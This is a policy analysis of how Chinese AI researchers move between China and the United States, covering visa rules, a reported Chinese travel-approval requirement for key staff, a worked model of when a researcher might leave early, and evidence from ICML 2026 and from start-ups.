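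With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true proportion of stayers could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. A bigger limitation is that these people had reached the United States by 2019, before the pandemic and before Chinese companies were training models close to the best in the world. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2025 faced a different choice. Sheehan and Zhuang warn that the United States may be keeping earlier arrivals while attracting fewer new ones.

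### What the counts miss

The conference figures would include Lin only if she had published at NeurIPS. Zhou, the hypothetical engineer who keeps long training runs from failing, might never write a paper, yet a competitor would value her more than most people who do. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their best models, so the figures also miss many of their strongest engineers. That probably makes the American share look smaller than it is.

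Author lists also include people who did little research. DeepSeek's V3 paper has 197 authors, of whom it credits 30 with labelling data and 17 with business and compliance work. The Carnegie sample implies that the 2025 conference had more than 25,000 authors, and calling all of them elite is a stretch. Some charts count only first authors. 席春迎 points out in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that a count of where first authors work reflects a trend in research but not a country's overall strength in AI.

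An institution's name doesn't always show where its researchers live. He Kaiming and his colleagues wrote one of the most cited papers in AI at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, work that would count as American by the employer's nationality but Chinese by location. He Kaiming now has posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. First degrees are also an imperfect guide to origin. MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged that using them misclassifies Chinese-born students who go to an American university at 18.

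A snapshot also counts people who have not yet had a chance to leave. A 23-year-old doctoral student in Beijing adds to the 69% who remained, even if she takes a job in California two years later. This could matter because recent cohorts are much larger. The China AI Atlas, a website that tracks careers through the profiles researchers create when submitting papers, has 1,480 people in its 2025 cohort, compared with 164 in its 2015 cohort. Many of the recent researchers haven't yet decided whether to return to China or stay abroad. In older cohorts, meaningful numbers of those who studied abroad came back, often years later.

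Whether China or the United States has more AI researchers depends on who is counted. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, also citing Digital Science, reports that China has more than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts developers as well as researchers, puts the United States first.

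### American pay and American visas

The highest known pay offers come from the United States. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million as it recruited for a new laboratory. Meta disputed that such offers were typical. According to a leaked list cited by 凤凰网, half of the laboratory's first members came from China. The Economist found that 15% of the people who worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

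Meta hired mainly from other American companies, so its offers moved more Chinese researchers between employers in California than out of China. Engineers in Hangzhou could still see from those offers what their skills might be worth. Ma describes pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. index.vn cites recruiters who say that top pay in China is now higher after tax and living costs. That may be true for ordinary senior researchers, but it is hard to believe for the few whom Meta wanted most.

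American visa policy has pushed in the other direction. In 2020, President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The proclamation applies based on where people have studied or worked, regardless of what they plan to research. In a Washington Post article that 凤凰网 summarised in November 2026, Ma called for the proclamation's repeal, arguing that American progress in AI depends heavily on researchers from China.

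US policy toward Chinese students became harder to predict in 2025. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August, President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Students choosing between doctoral programs in China and the US that summer could not know which statement would reflect US policy by their third year.

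In September 2025 Trump also ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the country. The order initially ran for 12 months. Immigration officials exempted most people already in the United States who were changing from another visa. Google would therefore normally owe no fee for hiring a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford, but a start-up bringing Lin from Hangzhou would owe the full amount. A company prepared to pay her millions could easily afford the fee, or could apply instead for a visa for people of extraordinary ability. The fee is a bigger obstacle for less famous engineers and smaller employers.

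Chinese researchers in the United States also face pressures unrelated to visas. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several Chinese engineers said American customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew. Many of the high-profile cases that prosecutors brought against Chinese researchers later collapsed. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that companies including Google and OpenAI had tightened staff screening over fears of Chinese espionage. The Shunyu Yao who left Anthropic cited its public hostility towards China as one of his reasons, though he moved to another American company.

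The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and the latest year, and by 80% in that last year alone, according to Stanford HAI, so arrivals were still at about 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier. The sudden drop may partly reflect delays in recording moves, but new restrictions and better jobs elsewhere could also have caused much of it. The figures cover all nationalities, and Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it.

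### Chinese jobs, grants and visas

Ten years ago, researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced AI models had few places to do so in China. They can now do it at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, working in their own language and living near their parents. Money could not easily replace this combination, which Sheehan and Zhuang regard as a strong attraction for Chinese researchers overseas.

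Several well-known people took such jobs in 2025. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, moved to ByteDance to lead research in its AI division. Tencent made the Shunyu Yao who had left OpenAI its chief AI scientist. Their returns don't show how many other researchers went back, but they give younger researchers in California an example to follow. *Reverse Brain Drain* (Chen et al., 2026) examines American funding cuts, American visa rules and Chinese recruitment packages as possible reasons leading scientists move.

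China has recruited overseas scientists since at least 2008, when it launched the Thousand Talents programme. After American investigators began to scrutinise participants, Chinese officials became less open about such schemes. In 2023 Reuters reported that a successor called Qiming was offering recruits signing bonuses, typically worth $420,000 to $700,000, and help with buying a home. The bonuses are large for a professor but modest compared with pay at the top American laboratories.

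In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, whereas an employer must file the petition for an American H-1B. China also offers foreigners lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times. The Carnegie figures suggest that these efforts had achieved little by 2025, when at most one or two authors in every 100 were foreigners working in China. The K visa was then only a few months old, but the language barrier and the distance from other leading laboratories would be hard to overcome with any visa.

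China can therefore realistically recruit only its own graduates, including those abroad. Apart from Meta's purchase of Manus, prominent moves directly from a Chinese AI company to an American one are harder to find than returns to China. Most Chinese researchers who end up in the United States go there as students, before any Chinese company depends on them.

*The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, an article from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes an analyst named Li who expects this competition to divide researchers by seniority. Elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. The American visa fee fits this prediction, but the Chinese approval requirement does not, since it reportedly restricts the elite and does not affect most students.

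### Confidence or fear

The figures are consistent with two explanations for the travel restrictions. One is that China is protecting expertise it now develops at home. On this view, officials restrict Lin because she knows things American companies would like to learn, and officials would restrict her even if they were sure she would come back. The other is that officials fear she won't come back, because the pay, freedom or prestige of a job in California might still tempt her.

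If officials want to protect expertise that Chinese companies already have, controls should tighten after those companies succeed, even while most graduates are choosing to stay. The controls should depend on what people know and loosen as that knowledge goes out of date. Relatives would rarely matter. If officials fear that researchers will leave, controls should follow departures or foreign job offers. Someone with an American degree, a house in California or a spouse abroad should face more suspicion than a colleague who has never left China, and officials would have good reason to restrict families too.

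The broad trend supports the first reading. The proportion of Chinese graduates working in China rose from 37% in 2019 to 69% in 2025, while staff at only a few firms are known to have faced travel controls. The approval requirement came too late to have caused that rise, and there was no general exodus to stop. DeepSeek's staff reportedly had to hand in their passports just after the company's greatest success, as one would expect if officials or executives suddenly saw something worth protecting.

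But losing the few people on a list would barely change an average. The Carnegie sample contained about 5,900 graduates of Chinese universities. If the 200 most valuable of those working in China moved to California, the proportion at home would fall only from 69% to about 66%. That would still look like a success, but the researchers' employers would be in serious trouble. Judging by the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, few of the 200 would return, so officials have a reason to act even if departures are rare.

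The requirement for relatives is the strongest evidence of a fear that researchers will emigrate, since it does more to discourage emigration than to prevent leaks. The foreign experience of DeepSeek's core team is weaker evidence of this fear, because people who have returned from abroad have shown that they are willing to live in China.

Officials are probably more worried about losing a small number of people whom a company could not quickly replace than about a general loss of talent. A government trying to prevent a general loss would start with students, since most future emigrants leave to study. No account of the requirement mentions students as a group, and the chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao Daily said his children could still apply to study abroad. Officials also seem fairly confident that China will keep producing enough good engineers. There is no separate published count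 of the people who would be hard to replace.

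## Effects on hiring, start-ups and scientific exchange

Researchers who hope to work abroad one day might leave now, before officials take an interest in them. Officials may want to keep only a few people who are hard to replace, but many more researchers can imagine becoming one of them. Soon after Bloomberg's May story, Tom's Hardware predicted such early departures and added that the requirement might discourage Chinese researchers already abroad from going home. heise online expected Chinese companies to become less attractive to people who want international careers.

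These were forecasts. In September, Bloomberg also predicted, in an article carried by The Business Times, that the extension to relatives was likely to have a further "chilling effect" on the industry. By early December 2026, nobody had published figures that could confirm or refute these predictions.

### When a researcher would leave early

Suppose officials have not yet put Lin on the list. Whether she should leave now depends on four things:

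- *p* is the chance that officials will list her if she stays.
- *V* is what the freedom to leave is worth to her.
- *r* is the share of that freedom she would lose on the list. It is 1 if officials refuse every trip and close to 0 if they approve nearly all of them.
- *C* is the cost of going now, including lost pay, lost colleagues and distance from her parents.

She does better by leaving if *p* × *r* × *V* is greater than *C*. In the table, *C* is always 500,000 yuan. All the numbers are invented.

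| Lin's situation | *p* | *r* | *V* (yuan) | Expected loss from staying (yuan) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing is unlikely | 10% | 1 | 2 million | 200,000 | Stay |
| Listing is fairly likely | 40% | 1 | 2 million | 800,000 | Leave |
| Listing is fairly likely, but officials approve most trips | 40% | 0.25 | 2 million | 200,000 | Stay |
| Listing is less likely, but would also restrict her family | 20% | 1 | 3 million | 600,000 | Leave |

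In the last case, Lin would stay if the list restricted only her, because the expected loss would be 400,000 yuan. Controls on relatives may therefore make it harder for listed people to leave, while giving their unlisted colleagues a stronger reason to go.

Once Lin is on the list, officials can keep her in China by refusing her travel applications, even if she would give up a great deal to leave. The requirement's overall effect depends on how many people like her it keeps in China and how many others it frightens away.

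Consider a hypothetical company with 100 researchers, ten of whom are on the list of staff who need approval to travel. Without the requirement, two of those ten would have moved abroad within three years. If officials stop both, but the requirement prompts three of the other 90 to leave, China has one researcher fewer than it would have had without it. Officials might still accept that result if a listed researcher is worth five others. However, the three who left would probably be better than average, because researchers whose work is starting to attract attention have the most reason to fear being listed.

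Officials can influence these decisions, though each option has a drawback. If they published the criteria, most researchers would learn that they were safe, but the rest would know when to leave. If they approved trips quickly, fewer people would fear the list, but a listed researcher who wanted to emigrate would need only one approval. The reported plan to add names over time gives unlisted researchers reason to raise their estimate of *p*.

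Some researchers might choose to stay and avoid notice, for example by turning down a promotion or keeping their names off an important paper. Nobody has reported such behaviour, and it would be hard to detect.

The same reasoning applies to people abroad. Tang, a hypothetical researcher in California, has an offer from a company in Hangzhou that is worth 600,000 yuan more to her than her present job. She values the freedom to leave China at 2 million yuan. Because the post is senior, she thinks there is a 40% chance she would be listed as needing travel approval. Her expected loss is therefore 800,000 yuan, more than the offer would gain her, so she declines. A new graduate with the same offer and a 5% chance of being listed would expect to lose only 100,000 yuan and would accept. If researchers think this way, the requirement discourages the experienced people whom Chinese companies most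 want.

The company could win Tang over by raising its offer by a little more than 200,000 yuan. Nusca reports that in May Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent. He probably said this before Bloomberg's story appeared, so he was speaking generally and not about the requirement.

### Why most researchers may stay

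An ordinary engineer's chance of being listed may be tiny. If officials listed 500 people (another invented number) out of the 51,000 active AI researchers Digital Science counts in China, the average chance would be about 1%. If the freedom to leave again were worth 2 million yuan, the expected loss would be 20,000 yuan, too little to be a likely reason to emigrate. The chance would be much higher for Zhou, whose method for stabilising training runs only four colleagues understand.

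Approvals may also be routine. A researcher whose colleagues regularly travel to Singapore will worry less about the requirement than one who knows about it only from the news.

Pay also gives staff a reason to stay. Semafor reported that ByteDance was offering its AI team special stock options to prevent defections, and that a Chinese robotics start-up had advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist. These offers are weak evidence of the travel requirement's effect, because Chinese employers also compete with one another. If the requirement prevented staff from taking foreign jobs, employers would have less need to match foreign pay, but they would still have to outbid one another, and Semafor describes a talent war within China.

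Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this argument when it claims that people who never left China are building its most advanced AI, since some of DeepSeek's researchers had American ties. But people who never planned to emigrate do lose less from a travel control.

American visa policy also discourages Chinese AI staff from leaving. In earlier years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), long delays in renewing visas left Chinese applicants unsure whether they could finish their American degrees. Anyone who remembers those delays may be reluctant to go now. Access to computing power encourages them to leave, because American laboratories can buy the best chips freely and Chinese ones cannot.

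### Machine-learning conferences

The best evidence of what happened after May comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's three main research meetings. It took place in Seoul from 6 to 11 July 2026, about six weeks after Bloomberg's first story. If the requirement had quickly stopped Chinese companies from sending their AI staff abroad, the effect should have been visible there.

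Chinese AI companies had a large presence at ICML 2026. *ICML 2026现场直击*, a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes it as perhaps the most concentrated appearance yet by Chinese AI at a leading international conference. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi were in the second-highest tier of sponsors, and Huawei, Tencent, Meituan and Baidu also paid for a presence. Alibaba had more than 170 papers accepted and Tencent more than 50.

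The visitors included technical staff as well as recruiters. Huawei sent senior technical experts, Meituan sent people from the team behind its LongCat model, and Kuaishou had technical leads from several core businesses at its booth. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher who now leads Xiaomi's MiMo model team, gave a talk on the company's latest models and drew a crowd at its booth the next day.

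Luo's job sounds like advanced AI work of strategic importance, so either she needed approval and got it in time, or the list of people who need it is narrower than many headlines implied. Either possibility supports the view that much ordinary travel can continue under the requirement, although one prominent traveller's case does not show how officials treat everyone else.

Seoul is also the capital of an American ally, and in 2025 officials had advised AI executives to avoid such countries. By July 2026 that advice either had lapsed, did not apply to these people, or made an exception for recruiting trips.

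Attendance figures are of limited help because ICML did not break them down by country. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people registered in person on the opening day, compared with a little over 8,000 in total at Vancouver in 2025. With that increase, the number of Chinese company researchers could have doubled while their share fell.

About 10% of participants at ICML in Seoul registered to attend online, up from less than 5% in Vancouver. A shortage of in-person places is a simpler explanation for the rise than travel controls. Weeks before the opening, ICML capped in-person places just below the venue's legal limit, and general registration sold out for the first time. A researcher who applied late could therefore have been unable to attend in person even with every permission needed to travel.

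Leiphone's article does not mention DeepSeek, but this proves little, because the article covers sponsors, booths and recruiting dinners, and DeepSeek rarely appeared in public even before the requirement. There also appears to be no public report of a Chinese company researcher who moved an ICML talk online or had a colleague give it because officials had refused a trip, though a reporter walking around the booths would be unlikely to learn of such a case.

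University travel also continued. According to Shandong University's *实验室博士生郑威同学参加ICML 2026会议*, one of its doctoral students presented his research at ICML 2026 in Seoul. Reports never described students as the target, so his trip mainly shows that academic travel had not stopped altogether.

The next large test of the requirement's effect on scientific exchange is the NeurIPS conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. Official satellite events in Atlanta and Paris start three days later (NeurIPS, 2026). The 2025 conference met mainly in San Diego, so many Chinese researchers who needed an American visa then can choose an Australian or French one this time. That alone might raise their attendance in 2026, even if the approval requirement keeps some company staff at home.

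Comparing companies with universities within China would avoid part of this problem, but no such comparison is known. Researchers could count how many accepted papers from Alibaba and from Chinese universities had an author who travelled from China in 2025 and in 2026. Visa refusals, distance and ticket shortages affect both groups. If the number fell only for company papers, the cause would probably be specific to companies, though it could still be commercial secrecy or a compliance department worried about export rules rather than the approval requirement.

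The most important effect might not show up even in good attendance data. Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", according to *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. Researchers would still share papers across borders, but they would have fewer chances to explain what the papers leave out. These conversations were apparently still happening in July. On the evening of 8 July alone, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi all held dinners in Seoul where students could talk to the companies' authors and technical leads.

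### Recruitment and people coming home

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, used its booth in Seoul to look for chief scientists, engineers and others. Leiphone reports that the institute was trying to draw overseas researchers back with its academic reputation and plentiful computing power. Leiphone cautions that it will take time to see how many of the people the companies met there join them.

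Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very high-profile Chinese scientists who had already left prestigious American posts for top jobs in China that year. The count covers all sciences and does not separate moves made before May from later ones. Such moves take months to arrange, so some of these scientists may have committed before they could have read about the requirement.

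Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control, became a professor at Zhejiang University. If Ye is a Chinese citizen and the university keeps its professors' passports, as other universities in the province do, Ye accepted a stricter control than the one Bloomberg described. Travel restrictions evidently don't deter everyone, though academics may expect them when engineers at private firms do not.

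Signs of people trying to leave early are weaker still. In August, Maya Wang, who works at an immigration agency in Beijing, described a surge in enquiries about New Zealand and said she often told clients "the earlier the better" (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*). This fits the prediction, but the agency's clients were members of the public with money to invest, and New Zealand had just expanded its visa for wealthy investors. Another Beijing resident said in the same article that colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before Order 841 took effect, but neither person mentioned AI staff.

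No recruiter appears to have said publicly since May that a candidate left China or refused to return because of the approval requirement. Candidates would have good reason to give a different explanation, especially if they still had family there.

### Start-ups and their investors

Unlike employees, founders can reduce their risk by registering the company in Singapore from the start and hiring there, so that no Chinese business has to move later. This would avoid some of the difficulties Manus ran into, but a founder who is a Chinese citizen could still face travel controls when trying to leave China after a family visit. There is no published count of AI founders who registered abroad from the start in 2025 or 2026.

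The closest evidence comes from interviews in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) about the outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July. Ellen Cheng, an entrepreneur in Singapore who hosts a podcast with Chinese AI founders, said the founders she works with were largely unfazed. She said many still wanted to reach the world market through Singapore, but knew that a base there did not free them from Chinese law on the export of talent and data.

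Liu Tingting, a lawyer at Stephenson Harwood who advises Chinese firms going abroad, expected investment in sensitive sectors to slow for a while. She thought AI and robotics companies would ask for more approvals than they needed because the limits were unclear. Celia Yin of RMA Group, which helps Chinese companies set up in South-east Asia, said firms were waiting to see how officials would apply the rules. She added that firms usually spend at least a year studying a foreign market before entering it.

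If Yin is right, six months is too short for the approval requirement to change where companies set up. If fewer start-ups move abroad in 2027, it will be hard to say why. The blocked sale of Manus, the reported instruction to refuse American capital, the investment rules and Order 841 all came within about five months of Bloomberg's first story, and any of them could make a founder hesitate to move.

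A listed founder might first feel the requirement when raising money. Suppose an investor in Singapore wants to meet Peng next week. If Peng needs approval and doesn't get it in time, he can send a colleague or make a video call, but investors back a twelve-person company mostly because of its founder. A careful investor might offer less money or insist that a co-founder live abroad. Foreign sales should be easier to protect, because most salespeople do no advanced AI work.

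No investor appears to have linked a lower valuation or a cancelled meeting to the travel approval requirement, and no company has publicly blamed it for a lost foreign sale. Companies that depend on official goodwill would be unlikely to do so.

### Meetings on AI safety

International meetings on AI safety are small, so a few absences can matter. Participants may discuss how they test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, a subject closely related to the information Chinese officials reportedly want to protect. A Chinese engineer who has run such tests can contribute more than a diplomat, but is also more likely to need permission to attend.

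No public account from June to early December 2026 appears to describe a researcher at a Chinese company missing a safety meeting, joining by video or sending a substitute because of the approval requirement. There is also no consistent record of attendance by company staff, so a decline can't be measured. Many Chinese participants in earlier meetings were academics, whose universities already controlled their travel.

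Earlier cases show that an absence from an international event could easily be misread as an effect of the travel requirement. DeepSeek's founder missed the Paris summit more than a year before the requirement became known. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, signed a set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but a company can sign a document without sending a researcher abroad.

Chinese officials have a reason to approve these trips, since a country that sends nobody has less influence over what the others agree on. Organisers could also hold meetings in Shanghai, where Chinese staff need no permission to travel, but American companies might then be reluctant to send researchers.
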